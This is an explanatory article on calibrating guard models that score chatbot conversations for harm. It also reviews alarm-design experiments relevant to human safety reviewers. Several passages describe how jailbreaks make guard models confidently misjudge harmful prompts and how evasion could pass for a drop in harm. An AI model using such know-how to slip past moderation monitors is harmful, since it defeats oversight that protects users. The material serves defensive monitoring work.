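A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Before each token, it computes a number called a logit for every token it could write next. A guard model's verdict is usually a single token, such as "safe" or "unsafe". *OpenGuardrails* (2025), which describes a moderation system with adjustable thresholds, turns the logits of those two tokens into a score:

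score = e^(logit of "unsafe") ÷ (e^(logit of "safe") + e^(logit of "unsafe"))

If "unsafe" has a logit of 5 and "safe" has a logit of 3, the score is 0.88. The formula always gives a number between 0 and 1, but it doesn't ensure that 88% of items scored 0.88 are harmful.

A developer can also ask the model to state its confidence, for example on a scale from 1 to 10. This is sometimes the only option because some companies don't disclose their models' token probabilities. Commercial moderation services are even harder to assess. *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) left them out of its tests because their scores can't simply be treated as probabilities.

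### Computing the calibration error

ECE is based on the classifier's confidence in its verdict, whichever verdict that is. With a threshold of 0.5, a classifier flags an item scored 0.9 with 90% confidence and passes an item scored 0.2 with 80% confidence. Suppose a test has 100 items:

| Confidence | Items | Average confidence | Correct verdicts | Gap | Gap × share of items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
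| 50–70% | 10 | 60% | 60% | 0 points | 0 |
| 70–90% | 20 | 80% | 70% | 10 points | 2.0 |
| 90–100% | 70 | 98% | 80% | 18 points | 12.6 |

The ECE is the sum of the last column, 14.6%. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) also describes the maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any bin (here 18 points). The paper found that neural networks of the time were overconfident, although a 2005 study had found earlier ones well calibrated. One likely reason is that once a network gets nearly all its training examples right, it can still improve its training score by becoming more confident.

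### Results for guard models

Liu and colleagues tested nine guard models on 12 public datasets. Average expected calibration error (ECE) on prompts ranged from 14.4% for WildGuard to 28.5% for the first version of Meta's Llama Guard. On chatbots' replies, it ranged from 11.4% to 28.0%. An ECE above 10% usually counts as poor. Several models gave most of their verdicts with more than 90% confidence.

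The averages combine very different results from individual datasets. Llama Guard had an ECE of 9.0% on a set of prompts from OpenAI and 68.1% on prompts from HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests. All 239 HarmBench prompts in the test were harmful, so an error that large means Llama Guard classified most of them as safe with high confidence.

Calibration was generally worse on jailbreaks. On a set of HarmBench prompts rewritten with various jailbreak methods, ECE ranged from 34.9% for WildGuard to 69.3% for Llama Guard. All six models that can judge prompts had a higher ECE on this set than their average across the other prompt datasets, although two did even worse on the plain HarmBench prompts. ECE alone doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. WildGuard's F1 of 92.8% on the jailbreak set implies that at least 87% of its verdicts were correct, so overconfidence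 can account for at most 13 points of its ECE, and the rest must come from correct verdicts with too little confidence. The models were better calibrated on the replies to these prompts, with ECEs between 12.1% and 30.8%.

Some of the errors seem to come from models reacting to the user's prompt when they should be judging the reply. When Liu and colleagues asked Llama Guard 3 to judge a blank reply, which is harmless whatever the prompt, it gave "safe" an average probability of 63% if the prompt was safe and 16% if the prompt was unsafe.

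*Safety-Flag* tested general-purpose language models as well as guards on about 1,400 items, half of them harmful, from seven benchmarks. Among the five general-purpose models it ranks, ECE ranged from 12.7% for OLMo-2-7B to 36.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Llama's ECE was 3.0% on the harmful items and 73.0% on the harmless ones, because it flagged nearly everything as harmful with high confidence. Live traffic is almost entirely harmless, so Llama's ECE there would probably be closer to 73% than to 37%.

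OLMo had the opposite problem. Its ECE was 31.0% on harmful items and 6.3% on harmless ones, and it missed 54% of the harmful items. Among the ranked models, it missed the most harm but had the lowest overall ECE, so a company choosing by overall ECE would have picked it.

The four guards in *Safety-Flag* were better calibrated on average, with ECEs from 7.6% to 17.8%, but one of them, ShieldGemma, missed half of the harmful items, partly because its policy covers only four types of harm. Most of the models in these studies are small and openly available, and a large developer's private classifiers may do better. GPT-4.1 mini, a commercial model, had an ECE of 14.6%.

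### Good ranking with bad probabilities

In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) compared their own guard, LLaDA-Guard, with 12 others. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard 8B was the best at ranking harmful items above harmless ones, with an average precision of 94.1%, compared with 92.7% for LLaDA-Guard. But Qwen3Guard had a higher expected calibration error (ECE), 13.8% compared with 8.8%, and was wrong with more than 90% confidence much more often.

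A classifier's scores can rank conversations correctly without being accurate probabilities. Suppose three conversations have true probabilities of harm of 0.2%, 2% and 20%, and a classifier scores them 0.6, 0.9 and 0.99. A reviewer who works down the queue will read them in the right order, although every score is far too high. A program that gave every conversation a score of 0.0001, the base rate in the example, would be perfectly calibrated but useless for ranking. Elkan noticed that naive Bayes classifiers, an older and simpler type, give probabilities that are too extreme but tend to rank cases correctly. He recommended finding the threshold by experiment.

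To see how the guards reach such extreme scores, Lek and colleagues also revealed prompts to them a tenth at a time. The scores of most guards often jumped from low to nearly certain when a suspicious phrase such as "credit card details" appeared, even if the rest of the prompt made it harmless. LLaDA-Guard's scores rose more gradually. It hides some of the words in a text and compares how well it can predict them when the text is labeled "safe" and when it is labeled "unsafe", so its score depends on more of the text than one phrase.

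The same score can also mean different things for different types of harm. *PGuard* (2026), which describes a guard for text and images, sets a separate threshold for each category. In one version of the guard, the thresholds for replies run from 10% to 99%.

### The top of the scale

ECE weights each bin by its number of items, so the few conversations in a top tier barely affect it. In the example of a million conversations a day, the top tier has 40 alerts and a precision of 75%. If the classifier scored them all at 0.99, the gap between score and precision would be 24 percentage points, but it would add only about 0.001 percentage points to the ECE.

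A more useful test measures recall under a limit on false positives. *Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025), a study from Apple, did this for a safety classifier based on Llama-3-8B, with and without written reasoning before the verdict. Reasoning improved accuracy, but when the threshold allowed at most 1% of harmless items to raise an alert, recall was 40.0% without reasoning and 13.8% with it. On the XSTest dataset, the reasoning version caught 97.4% of harmful items at the default threshold and none at the stricter one.

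Reasoning had this effect because it made the classifier more certain of its mistakes. In one example, the classifier's estimate of the probability that a harmless prompt was unsafe rose from 9% to 99% as it wrote out its reasoning. Mistakes like this get the same scores as harmful prompts, so raising the threshold can't remove them.

In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, Na (2026) found the same problem in a guard for text and images. The guard gave 99.8% of items a score at or next to 0 or 1, and at a false positive rate of 1% it kept only about a tenth of its recall. A low ECE doesn't guarantee few false alarms either. Na's own guard, which doesn't reason, had an ECE of 4.3%, but it interrupted 28.5% of harmless replies when it checked them sentence by sentence with a threshold of 0.5.

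Stated confidence does better on average across the scale than at the top of it. In *Safety-Flag*, it had a lower expected calibration error than token probabilities for every general-purpose model. But Chegini and colleagues tested the reasoning model QwQ-32B answering without reasoning, and found that at a 1% false positive rate, stated confidence caught an average of 10.0% of harmful items, and none on five of nine datasets. Token probabilities caught 30.6%. Stated confidence takes only a few distinct values, so many items are tied and no threshold can separate them.

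Chegini and colleagues told QwQ-32B, with reasoning on, to flag a text only if it was at least 90% certain. This raised its recall on one dataset from 21.5% to 40.1% at the same 1% false positive rate. Averaging the scores with and without reasoning also worked well, but they tested that on detecting false statements, not on safety.

Even a false positive rate of 1% would mean 10,000 false alerts a day in the example, where the top tier has 10. Benchmarks are too small to test a threshold that strict. *Safety-Flag* has about 700 harmless items. If a classifier flagged none of them, its actual false positive rate could still be as high as 0.43% (the upper limit at 95% confidence), or about 4,300 false alerts a day. Confirming a rate of 0.001% would take about 300,000 harmless conversations with no false alerts.

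### Repairing the scores

Several methods use a set of items with known labels to correct a classifier's scores without changing the classifier. They are easiest to follow in terms of odds. A probability of 0.9 corresponds to odds of 0.9 ÷ 0.1, or 9 to 1. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, which is 2.2 for a probability of 0.9 and 0 for a probability of 0.5. For a guard with two verdict tokens, the log-odds are the difference between the two logits.

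*Temperature scaling* divides a score's log-odds by a number T, called the temperature. To fit it, a developer tries values of T on the labelled items and keeps the one that makes the correct labels most probable. With T = 3, the log-odds of a 0.99 score shrink from 4.6 to 1.5, so the score becomes 0.82. The order of the scores doesn't change, and neither does any verdict at a threshold of 0.5, because a score of 0.5 has log-odds of zero and so stays at 0.5.

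In *Safety-Flag*, the best temperatures ranged from 2.7 to 9.0, and temperature scaling reduced expected calibration error (ECE) by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. Llama-3.1-8B's ECE fell from 36.8% to 11.8%, but the model still flagged 85% of the harmless items. For Na's guard, ECE fell from 4.3% to 1.5%.

Liu and colleagues fitted T on one dataset, used it on all the others, and got much smaller gains. Llama Guard's average ECE on prompts fell only from 28.5% to 26.3%, and WildGuard's ECE on the jailbreak prompts fell from 34.9% to 34.3%. MD-Judge's average ECE on replies rose from 11.4% to 14.5%. *Safety-Flag* most likely got larger gains because it fitted T on a random half of its items and tested it on the other half, so both halves contained the same kinds of text. Guo and colleagues say their methods assume this similarity. A company whose users keep inventing new jailbreaks is closer to the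 situation Liu and colleagues tested.

*Platt scaling* multiplies a score's log-odds by a number a and adds a number b. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes temperature scaling as the special case where b is zero. Adding b can correct a classifier that flags too much. If a = 1/3 and b = −2, a score of 0.99 becomes 0.39 and a score of 0.5 becomes 0.12. Scores keep their order as long as a is positive.

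*Isotonic regression* sorts the labelled items by score and fits a series of steps that never fall, without assuming a formula. Suppose 10% of the items scored 0.6 to 0.7 are harmful, 8% of those scored 0.7 to 0.8, and 30% of those scored 0.8 to 0.9. Because 8% is lower than 10%, the method merges the first two groups. If they are the same size, every item in them gets a probability of 9%, and items in the third get 30%. The method can fit almost any pattern, but it needs more labelled items and removes the ranking within each step.

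Guo and colleagues found that temperature scaling worked best on most of their datasets. Isotonic regression has an advantage for alert tiers because it can fit the top of the scale separately from the rest, if the company has enough verdicts there.

Liu and colleagues also tried a method that needs no labelled items. They gave the guard a blank input, measured how far its output favoured "safe" or "unsafe", and corrected later scores for that bias. WildGuard's ECE on jailbreak prompts fell from 34.9% to 26.2%, but on ordinary prompts it rose from 14.4% to 24.1%.

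Retraining the guard is slower. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) trained guards to give similar scores to reworded versions of the same text. This reduced ECE by 35–40% for the Llama Guard models but left it at 23–29% on the BeaverTails dataset. *ProbGuard* (2026) trains a guard to estimate risk directly from the first few words of a reply. Its training targets come from language models' output probabilities, so good calibration against them would not prove that the estimates match the rate of harm in live traffic.

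### Correcting for the base rate

Calibration on test data that is half harmful gives probabilities that are right only where half of all items are harmful. Elkan's correction for a change in base rate has to come after the other repairs. Suppose a score of 0.9 is perfectly calibrated on the test data, and one conversation in 10,000 is harmful in live traffic:

- odds on the test data: 0.9 ÷ 0.1 = 9
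- base-rate odds in the test: 0.5 ÷ 0.5 = 1
- base-rate odds in live traffic: 0.0001 ÷ 0.9999 = 1/9,999
- corrected odds: 9 × (1/9,999) ÷ 1 = 1/1,111
- corrected probability: 1 ÷ 1,112 = 0.09%

The same steps give the live probabilities for other scores:

| Calibrated score on half-harmful data | Probability of harm in live traffic |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.01% |
| 90% | 0.09% |
| 99% | 1.0% |
| 99.9% | 9.1% |
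| 99.99% | 50% |

The thresholds for routine and urgent review, 1.25% and 16.7%, correspond to test scores of 99.2% and 99.95%, both in the top 1% of the scale. A guard whose scores are nearly all close to 0% or 100% can't separate routine from urgent cases.

In log-odds, the correction subtracts 9.2 from every score. A company that fits Platt scaling on representative live traffic doesn't need a separate correction, because b will already include it. Fitting on benchmark data and then correcting is riskier, because Elkan's formula holds only if nothing but the base rate has changed. Benchmarks often include harmless prompts chosen because they look dangerous, which would make the corrected probability too low for ordinary traffic.

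The correction also requires the base rate. If one conversation in 1,000 is harmful instead of one in 10,000, the score of 0.9 means a 0.9% chance that a conversation is harmful instead of 0.09%. To estimate the base rate, the company has to know how much harm its classifier misses.

### Auditing below the threshold

Reviewers' verdicts are the best source of labels from live traffic, but they normally cover only flagged conversations. Reviewers can look for missed harm by reading a random sample of unflagged conversations, though 1,000 are too few to estimate recall reliably in the example. The lowest threshold leaves about 995,000 conversations a day without an alert. Suppose reviewers read 1,000 of them and find nothing harmful. If a share q of the unflagged conversations were harmful, the chance of a clean sample would be (1 − q)^1,000, which falls to 5% when q is 0.3%. At 95% confidence,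 there could therefore still be about 3,000 missed harmful conversations a day. The classifier catches 90, so its recall could be as low as 3%. A clean sample is consistent with both that figure and the example's actual recall of 90%, where only 10 harmful conversations are missed.

Larger samples lower the upper limit slowly. If reviewers read 1,000 unflagged conversations every day for 30 days and found no misses, the limit would fall to about 100 misses a day. This assumes the miss rate stayed the same all month, but a new jailbreak could change it.

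Sampling by score is more efficient, because missed harm is more likely just below the threshold than at the bottom of the scale. Suppose reviewers divide the same 1,000 readings among three bands of unflagged conversations, and 8 of the 10 missed conversations are in the highest band:

| Score band | Conversations | Read | Each one read represents | Harmful found | Estimated harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
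| Just below the threshold | 5,000 | 800 | 6.25 | 1 | 6 |
| Lower | 90,000 | 150 | 600 | 0 | 0 |
| Lowest | 900,000 | 50 | 18,000 | 0 | 0 |

Reviewers now have about a 75% chance of finding at least one missed conversation, compared with 1% for the random sample. To estimate the total, the company weights each harmful conversation found by the number of conversations it represents. It needs the same weights when it uses these verdicts to refit the calibration. Otherwise the band just below the threshold would count for far too much, and the fitted probabilities would be too high.

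However, the sample gives very little information about the lowest band. If all 50 conversations read from that band are harmless, the upper limit is still about 52,000 harmful conversations, and finding one among the 50 would add 18,000 to the estimate. If a new jailbreak causes harmful conversations to get very low scores, this sample is worse at finding them than a purely random one. A company can reduce the risk by keeping part of the sample random and by reading unflagged conversations that other sources, such as user reports or a different classifier, mark as suspicious.

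Mistaken verdicts matter more here than in the alert queue. A reviewer who wrongly judges one harmless conversation in 1,000 to be harmful would find, on average, one false "miss" in a random sample of 1,000. Scaled up to a full day's conversations, that would look like about 1,000 misses. A second reviewer should therefore check every conversation the first judges harmful. Even published benchmarks contain disputable labels. Two language models relabelled a sample of *Safety-Flag*'s items, and their chance-corrected agreement with the existing labels was 0.87 and 0.89 overall, but only 0.61 and 0.68 for items from one of the benchmarks.

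### When to recalibrate

A calibration can become wrong when the traffic, the chatbot or the classifier changes. This is called drift. The company makes some of these changes itself, so it can recalibrate before they take effect. Liu and colleagues found that WildGuard's ECE on replies to jailbreak prompts was 9.2% for one chatbot and 37.3% for another. Each chatbot had only about 60 replies, so some of the difference may be chance, but it is a good reason to recheck the scores after replacing the chatbot.

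Changing the classifier's instructions can have an even larger effect. *Safety-Flag* asked models to answer (A) to flag an item and (B) to pass it, then swapped the letters. On one benchmark, the swap raised the share of harmless items that OLMo flagged from 3% to 73%. Rewording the instructions without swapping the letters generally had less effect, but it cut the share of harmless items that Llama flagged on another benchmark from 97% to 49%.

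Users' behaviour changes without notice, so the company has to monitor the precision of each tier. The top tier in the example gets 280 alerts a week, of which about 210 should be harmful. If precision hasn't changed, the number of harmful alerts will usually fall between about 195 and 225, so a week with only 180 would be a reason to investigate. A single day's 40 alerts are enough to reveal only a large change.

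Comparing tiers can help the company work out why precision has fallen. If harmful conversations become ten times rarer and nothing else changes, precision falls in every tier, from 75% to 23% in the top one and from 14% to 1.6% in the middle one. The company can then correct for the new base rate and keep the rest of the calibration. If precision falls in only one tier, the relation between score and harm has changed, and the company needs to refit the calibration with new labels.

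A successful jailbreak can look like a fall in the base rate. If nine-tenths of harmful users adopt a jailbreak that keeps their conversations below the lowest threshold, precision falls in every tier by the same amount as if those users had left. A company that corrected for a lower base rate would then raise its thresholds while harm was going undetected. The company can't distinguish the two cases from the alerts alone, so it should check its samples of unflagged conversations and any outside reports before raising the thresholds.

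## Laboratory experiments: graded alarms compared with a single alarm

A company can set its thresholds well and still miss harmful conversations if its reviewers stop taking alerts seriously. Psychologists have studied how people respond to unreliable alarms by asking volunteers, usually students, to watch a simulated machine while doing another task. The experimenters know which alarms are true, so they can count how many true alarms the volunteers ignore.

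### Crying wolf

In the cry-wolf effect, operators respond to warnings slowly or not at all. Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) attributed this to the rarity of real danger. *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995) reports a test of alarms with a precision of 25%, 50% and 75%. About 90% of participants matched their response rate to the precision, responding to roughly three in four alarms when three in four were true. The other 10% responded to all alarms or to none.

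Matching is a poor strategy for someone who can't tell true alarms from false ones. At a precision of 75%, responding to a random 75% of alarms is right 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25), while responding to all of them is right 75% of the time.

Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, tested a wider range of precision in four experiments with 256 people. In the first, 56 students ran a simulated chemical plant. They did sums to order chemicals, and about six times a minute they decided whether to send a container of the finished product for rework or let it pass. Their only information about the container was a green or red light. They earned two points for a correct decision and lost two for either kind of mistake. Each student had an alarm with a precision of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%, and learned before the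 main test how often it was right.

At a precision of 10%, students responded to about 16% of alarms by the second half of the test. At 70% and 90%, they responded to nearly all. Matching was less common than in the earlier study because most students responded to nearly every alarm or nearly none. Of the 35 students whose alarms were right half the time or less, 16 ignored more than 90% of them.

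When a miss and a false alarm lose the same number of points, acting on an alarm is worthwhile only if it has at least a 50% chance of being correct. Students whose alarms had a precision of 10% or 30% therefore earned the most points by ignoring them all. The cry-wolf effect is dangerous when a miss is much worse than a false alarm and people still respond as if the two were equally bad.

### When people can check the alarm

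A safety reviewer can read the conversation before deciding. Manzey and colleagues gave 80 other students a similar option in their second experiment. Students could open a picture that always showed whether the container was faulty, but each check took about eight seconds, during which they could not do their sums.

The cry-wolf effect almost disappeared. Even at a precision of 10%, students checked most alarms and made the right decision on 98% of them. At a precision of 70%, they made the right decision on only 82%, because they acted on more alarms without checking. The extra checking left less time for the other task, and students in the groups with a precision of 50% or less completed about 61 orders per block, compared with 75 in the first experiment.

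Lengthening each check to about 14 seconds made little difference, but adding a third task had a larger effect. With the third task, students whose alarms had a precision of 10% ignored most of them, and 3 of the 12 ignored more than 90%. At 30% precision, checking was still the most common response. The groups were small, but the results suggest that a review team should worry about overload at least as much as about how long each check takes.

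### Two and three alert levels

Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz proposed graded alarms in 1988. The usual design keeps a low first threshold, so that the machine misses little, and adds a higher one that separates strong alerts from weak ones. People may still ignore some alerts, but they can choose to ignore the ones most likely to be false. In the original test, which had only four participants, graded alarms helped only when their other task was hard.

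Papers on graded alarms count the silent state, usually a green light, as a stage, so a "three-stage" system normally has two alert levels and a "four-stage" system has three. A company whose only alerts are for routine and urgent review would have a three-stage system by this count.

*Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, by Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk, summarises an experiment in which Wiczorek and Manzey compared one alert level with two in the simulated plant. The single alarm had a precision of 43%, and people responded to about 70% of its alerts. The graded alarm raised the same number of alerts but divided them into alarms (88% precision) and warnings (29% precision). People responded to 99% of the alarms and 31% of the warnings. Their overall response rate was only 47%, so the cry-wolf effect persisted, but it shifted to the warnings, where ignoring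 an alert was more often the right choice.

The later experiment by Wiczorek and colleagues added a third alert level. Each of 44 students used one of three alarm designs to judge 100 containers, 30 of them faulty. The designs distinguished faulty containers from non-faulty ones equally well, and each raised 68 alerts. The numbers of true alerts in this table were calculated from the published precision of each level.

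| Design | Alert level | Alerts | True alerts | Alerts people acted on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One level | Alarm | 68 | 29 | 38 |
| Two levels | Alarm | 16 | 14 | 16 |
| Two levels | Warning | 52 | 15 | 12 |
| Three levels | Alarm | 16 | 14 | 16 |
| Three levels | Upper warning | 18 | 9 | 12 |
| Three levels | Lower warning | 34 | 6 | 1 |

Students made fewer wrong decisions with two levels than with one, and fewer still with three. The improvement came mainly from fewer needless repairs. The number of faulty containers they missed did not differ significantly between the designs.

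The table helps to explain this. Students couldn't tell true alerts from false ones within a level, so their expected errors can be estimated. With one level, they would make about 22 needless repairs and miss 14 faulty containers. With two levels, they would make about 11 needless repairs and miss 12 or 13 faulty containers, and with three levels, they would make about 9 and miss about 10. The second level halves the needless repairs but barely affects the misses, because students who respond to few warnings also leave most of the 15 faulty containers among them unrepaired. The third level may reduce misses a little, but an experiment with about 15 people per group could easily fail to detect a difference that small.

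The two experiments also differ on whether grading leaves more time for other work. Wiczorek and Manzey found that people with a graded alarm completed more orders, but the later experiment found no difference. This may be because students in the later experiment responded to only 56% of the single alarms, so they had already freed up time by ignoring the rest.

### A stricter single alarm

A designer can raise the precision of the alerts people respond to by adding levels, or by keeping one alarm and raising its threshold. Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey (2019), in *Do we really need more stages?*, tested the second option with 60 students and analysed data from 59. They used the same three designs as before and added a single alarm with a stricter threshold, set between the upper and lower warnings of the three-level design. This added alarm had a precision of 69%.

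Students who used the strict alarm missed fewer faulty containers than any other group, although the alarm itself missed more than the other designs did. They also had the highest sensitivity, a measure of how well a person and an alarm together distinguish faulty containers from sound ones. Three alert levels gave significantly better sensitivity than the original single alarm, but two levels did not. Sensitivity did not differ significantly between two and three levels.

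The strict alarm performed best because all the students in that group followed it, responding to its alarms and leaving the green lights alone so consistently that they ended with identical scores. Based on the published figures, the strict alarm failed to flag seven or eight of the 30 faulty containers. The looser single alarm failed to flag only about one, but students ignored so many of its alerts that they missed more faulty containers than the strict alarm's group did.

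This is a serious objection to adding tiers, and it comes from researchers who had earlier reported benefits from them. However, the scoring favoured the strict alarm. Students lost two points for any wrong decision, so a repair was worthwhile only if a fault was more than 50% likely. The looser alarm's precision was 43%, so students had a reason to ignore it. The table below uses the approximate counts from the three-level design to compare simple ways of responding, first with equal penalties for a miss and a needless repair, then with a penalty ten times as large for a miss.

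| Response | Faulty containers missed | Needless repairs | Cost if both errors cost 1 | Cost if a miss costs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore every alert | 30 | 0 | 30 | 300 |
| Obey the looser alarm | 1 | 39 | 40 | 49 |
| Obey the strict alarm | 7 | 11 | 18 | 81 |

If a miss is as bad as a needless repair, the strict alarm is best, and ignoring the looser alarm is better than obeying it. Once a miss is more than about five times as bad, it's better to obey the looser alarm. Students might also have responded to more of the looser alarm's alerts if the penalty for a miss had been larger, but Zirk and colleagues did not test that.

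A strict threshold would also reduce recall far more for a chatbot company than it did in the experiment. The experiment's strict alarm had a precision of 69% and still flagged about three-quarters of the faulty containers, because faulty containers were common. In the example of a million conversations a day, the threshold with a precision of 75% misses 70 of the 100 harmful conversations, however seriously reviewers treat its alerts.

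Zirk and colleagues doubted that designers would choose an alarm that misses more, since they could be held responsible for whatever it missed. They suggested three alert levels as a compromise. They also thought a strict threshold might suit hospital monitors, because a patient's condition often worsens over time, so the alarm would come late instead of not at all. Some misuse also develops over time, and a user who returns to the same plan over several days gives the classifier more chances to flag him than one who gets what he needs in a single conversation.

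### Turning three levels back into two

Students given three alert levels often used the system like a single alarm. In the experiment by Zirk and colleagues, 10 of the 14 students in the three-level group ignored nearly all the lower warnings, treating them like a green light. Half of the group responded to nearly all the upper warnings, as they did to the alarms. A student who did both was in effect using the system as a single alarm with a strict threshold. Wiczorek and colleagues had suggested this explanation in 2014, after students in their experiment responded to 12 of 18 upper warnings but only 1 of 34 lower ones.

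Students could only repair a container or leave it alone, so they needed to sort the alerts into only two groups. A third label could at most help them decide where to divide the alerts. This is a simpler explanation for the result than an inability to handle more than two levels.

People used the alert levels differently in a version of Wiczorek and Manzey's experiment that gave them a third action, checking a container before deciding. Those with two alert levels checked the container after 92% of warnings but only 37% of alarms, and after the other 63% of alarms they repaired it without checking. They mostly ignored the green lights, so each level had its own typical response. This agrees with the point from decision theory that a tier is useful only if it triggers its own action. It also means that the experiments with only two actions are a poor test of a scheme that combines logging,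 routine review and urgent review.

Experiments with still more levels have found little further benefit. *The more the better?* (Balaud and Manzey, 2015) tested alarms with three, four and five stages on 48 participants. People made more correct decisions with four or five stages than with three, but four and five did not differ significantly. In an older experiment by Shurtleff, people identified shapes as friends or foes with help from a binary alarm or one with four, six or eight stages. The four-stage and eight-stage alarms beat the binary one, but the graded alarms did not differ significantly from one another. St. John and Manes found that a six-stage alarm beat a binary one in a visual search, but did not compare it with a simpler graded alarm. On this evidence, a third alert level may be worth having, but there is no good case for a fourth.

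### Experiments that found no benefit

Graded alarms help less when people can check the evidence. In the version of Wiczorek and Manzey's experiment with checking, people made equally few wrong decisions with one alert level and with two, but those with the graded alarm saved time by skipping many checks and completed more orders. That advantage may be fragile. Wiczorek, Balaud and Manzey made checking more burdensome in *Investigating benefits of likelihood alarm systems in presence of alarm validity information* and found no benefit of graded alarms over binary ones.

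Skipping checks to save time would be risky in safety review. In the experiment, 2 of the 16 top-level alarms were false, and participants lost two points for a needless repair. If reviewers closed top-tier accounts without reading the conversations, one in four of those users in the worked example would lose an account by mistake. Reviewers should therefore use the top tier to decide when to read a conversation, but still read every conversation in it.

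Wickens and Colcombe, in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, found that graded alerts had no general benefit and sometimes made performance worse. In two experiments, each with 12 student pilots, the pilots used a joystick to keep a cursor on target while watching a display of nearby aircraft for any that would come too close. They were assisted by an alert that had either one level, a plain warning, or two levels, a warning and a weaker "maybe". Compared with the single-level alert, the graded alert did not improve the pilots' accuracy in either experiment. It made their joystick control about 7% worse in the first experiment and reduced their accuracy in the second when the joystick task was hard.

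The "maybe" signal marked aircraft that would pass just inside or just outside the limit. These were also the hardest cases to judge from the display, so pilots may have learned little from the signal that they couldn't see for themselves. Reviewers could have the same problem with a middle tier full of conversations like the would-be novelist's, where both the classifier and the reviewer are unsure.

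Wickens and Colcombe also found the opposite of what Zirk and colleagues found about thresholds. Their second experiment used a lower threshold, with four false alarms for every miss, compared with one in the first. Pilots detected conflicts much more accurately and controlled the joystick better. The comparison isn't perfect, because each experiment had different pilots and the alert was slightly better in the second. Wickens and Colcombe could not fully explain why the improvement was so large.

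The results disagree less once precision is taken into account. About half of the aircraft in the pilots' experiments were real conflicts, so even at the lower threshold the alert had a precision of about 70%. Manzey and colleagues found that people respond to nearly all alarms at that level, even when they can't check them. Zirk and colleagues' looser alarm had a precision of 43%, low enough for many people to start ignoring it. Lowering a threshold may therefore be fairly safe while most alerts remain true, but risky once most are false. Wickens and Colcombe likewise warned against applying their result to much lower thresholds.

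The most recent experiment tested whether the best design depends on the machine's accuracy. Zhou (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, gave 18 graduate students up to nine seconds to decide whether an X-ray image of a bag contained a forbidden item, such as a knife or a gun. An automated aid classified 70%, 80% or 90% of the images correctly, with six students at each level. The binary version labelled bags "Danger" or "Safe". The graded version added "Warning" and "Possible safe" for less certain cases, so it graded the non-alerts as well as the alerts.

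At 90% accuracy, students did significantly worse with the graded aid than with the binary one, and worse than the aid would have done alone. At 70% and 80%, the two aids did not differ significantly. Zhou recommends graded alarms for less accurate systems and binary alarms for accurate ones, but only the recommendation for accurate systems has statistical support. Even that support comes from only six people, so one or two who found the extra labels confusing could have caused much of the drop.

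Zhou also tried hiding the bags that the aid classified as safe, which is close to what happens to conversations that a classifier doesn't flag. At 70% accuracy, this would hide 9 of every 30 forbidden items, and students had less faith in this method than in either alarm. At 90% they rated it highest, although most of the differences in their ratings were not statistically significant. The students knew how accurate the aid was, but safety reviewers usually don't know how much harm their classifier misses, so they have less reason to feel reassured when it doesn't flag a conversation.

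### From students to safety reviewers

*Effects of Workload and Likelihood Information on Human Response to Alarm Signals* (Bustamante and Bliss, 2005) reports the experiment closest to safety review. Thirty students did flying tasks on one screen while a second screen, off to the side, raised alarms about two engines. To respond, a student had to turn away from the flying tasks, call up the oil temperature and pressure, and decide whether there was a problem. Each half-hour session had 100 alarms, of which 18 were true. This 18% precision is close to the middle tier's 14% in the worked example.

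Every student used both a single alarm and a graded one. The graded alarm had 16 high-level alerts, 14 of them true, and 84 low-level alerts, 4 of them true. With the single alarm, students looked up the data for 56% of true alarms and 54% of false ones, so they were choosing almost at random. With the graded alarm, they looked up the data for 80% of true alarms and 27% of false ones. They found about 14 real problems instead of 10 and checked about 36 alarms instead of 54. The graded alarm improved responses to true alarms more when the flying tasks were harder.

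This is the best laboratory evidence for putting alerts into tiers, because grading improved both recall and workload even though students could check the evidence. But the problems that students still missed were mostly in the lower level. If they opened true and false alarms at the same rate within each level, the published rates imply that they opened about 96% of high-level alerts and 25% of low-level ones, and so missed three of the four real problems in the lower level.

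The scoring encouraged them to do so. Counting the points for the final decision, a student who ignored a true alarm scored six points less than one who opened it and fixed the problem. Opening a false alarm and cancelling it scored one point less than ignoring it. Opening an alarm was therefore worthwhile only if it had at least a one-in-seven chance of being true, and the time it took from flying raised that threshold. The low-level alerts had a chance of about one in 20. In the worked example, a planned mass attack justified review at a chance of one in 8,000, so neglecting the lower tier in this way could be disastrous.

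In most of the other experiments, 30% of containers or bags were faulty or dangerous, so harm was more common than it is in live traffic. But reviewers see mainly alerts, so the precision of those alerts affects their experience more than how common harm is overall. The top and middle tiers in the worked example have precision within the range that researchers have tested. The bottom tier's precision, 0.6%, is far below the lowest in any of these experiments, so they don't show how people would treat 161 alerts for each harmful conversation.

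Reviewers also have less clear evidence than the students did in the laboratory. Students who opened the picture of a container got a definite answer, but a reviewer who opens the would-be novelist's conversation may still not know whether he is writing a novel. Inconclusive checks could make her rely more on the tier label, or stop checking weak alerts because she seldom learns anything from them. None of these experiments shows which is more likely.

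An alert in a review queue also stays open until someone closes it, whereas an alarm in the simulated plant expired after a few seconds. Students who ignored an alarm could continue with a task that earned them points, while a reviewer who skips an alert usually has another to read. The students worked for an hour or two at most, but a reviewer may see false alerts every working day for years. Longer exposure could make the cry-wolf effect worse, or reviewers could learn from experience which weak alerts deserve attention.

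Where misses are much worse than false alarms, Manzey and colleagues recommend that organisations tell operators exactly what to do when an alarm sounds instead of letting them decide whether to respond. Airlines already require pilots to follow their collision-avoidance system. A company could similarly assign every alert in a high-severity tier to a named reviewer and require her to record a decision. She could no longer ignore the alert, but she could still skim the conversation and close it within seconds. The experiments on graded alarms measured whether people responded, so they give little indication of how carefully a reviewer would read.

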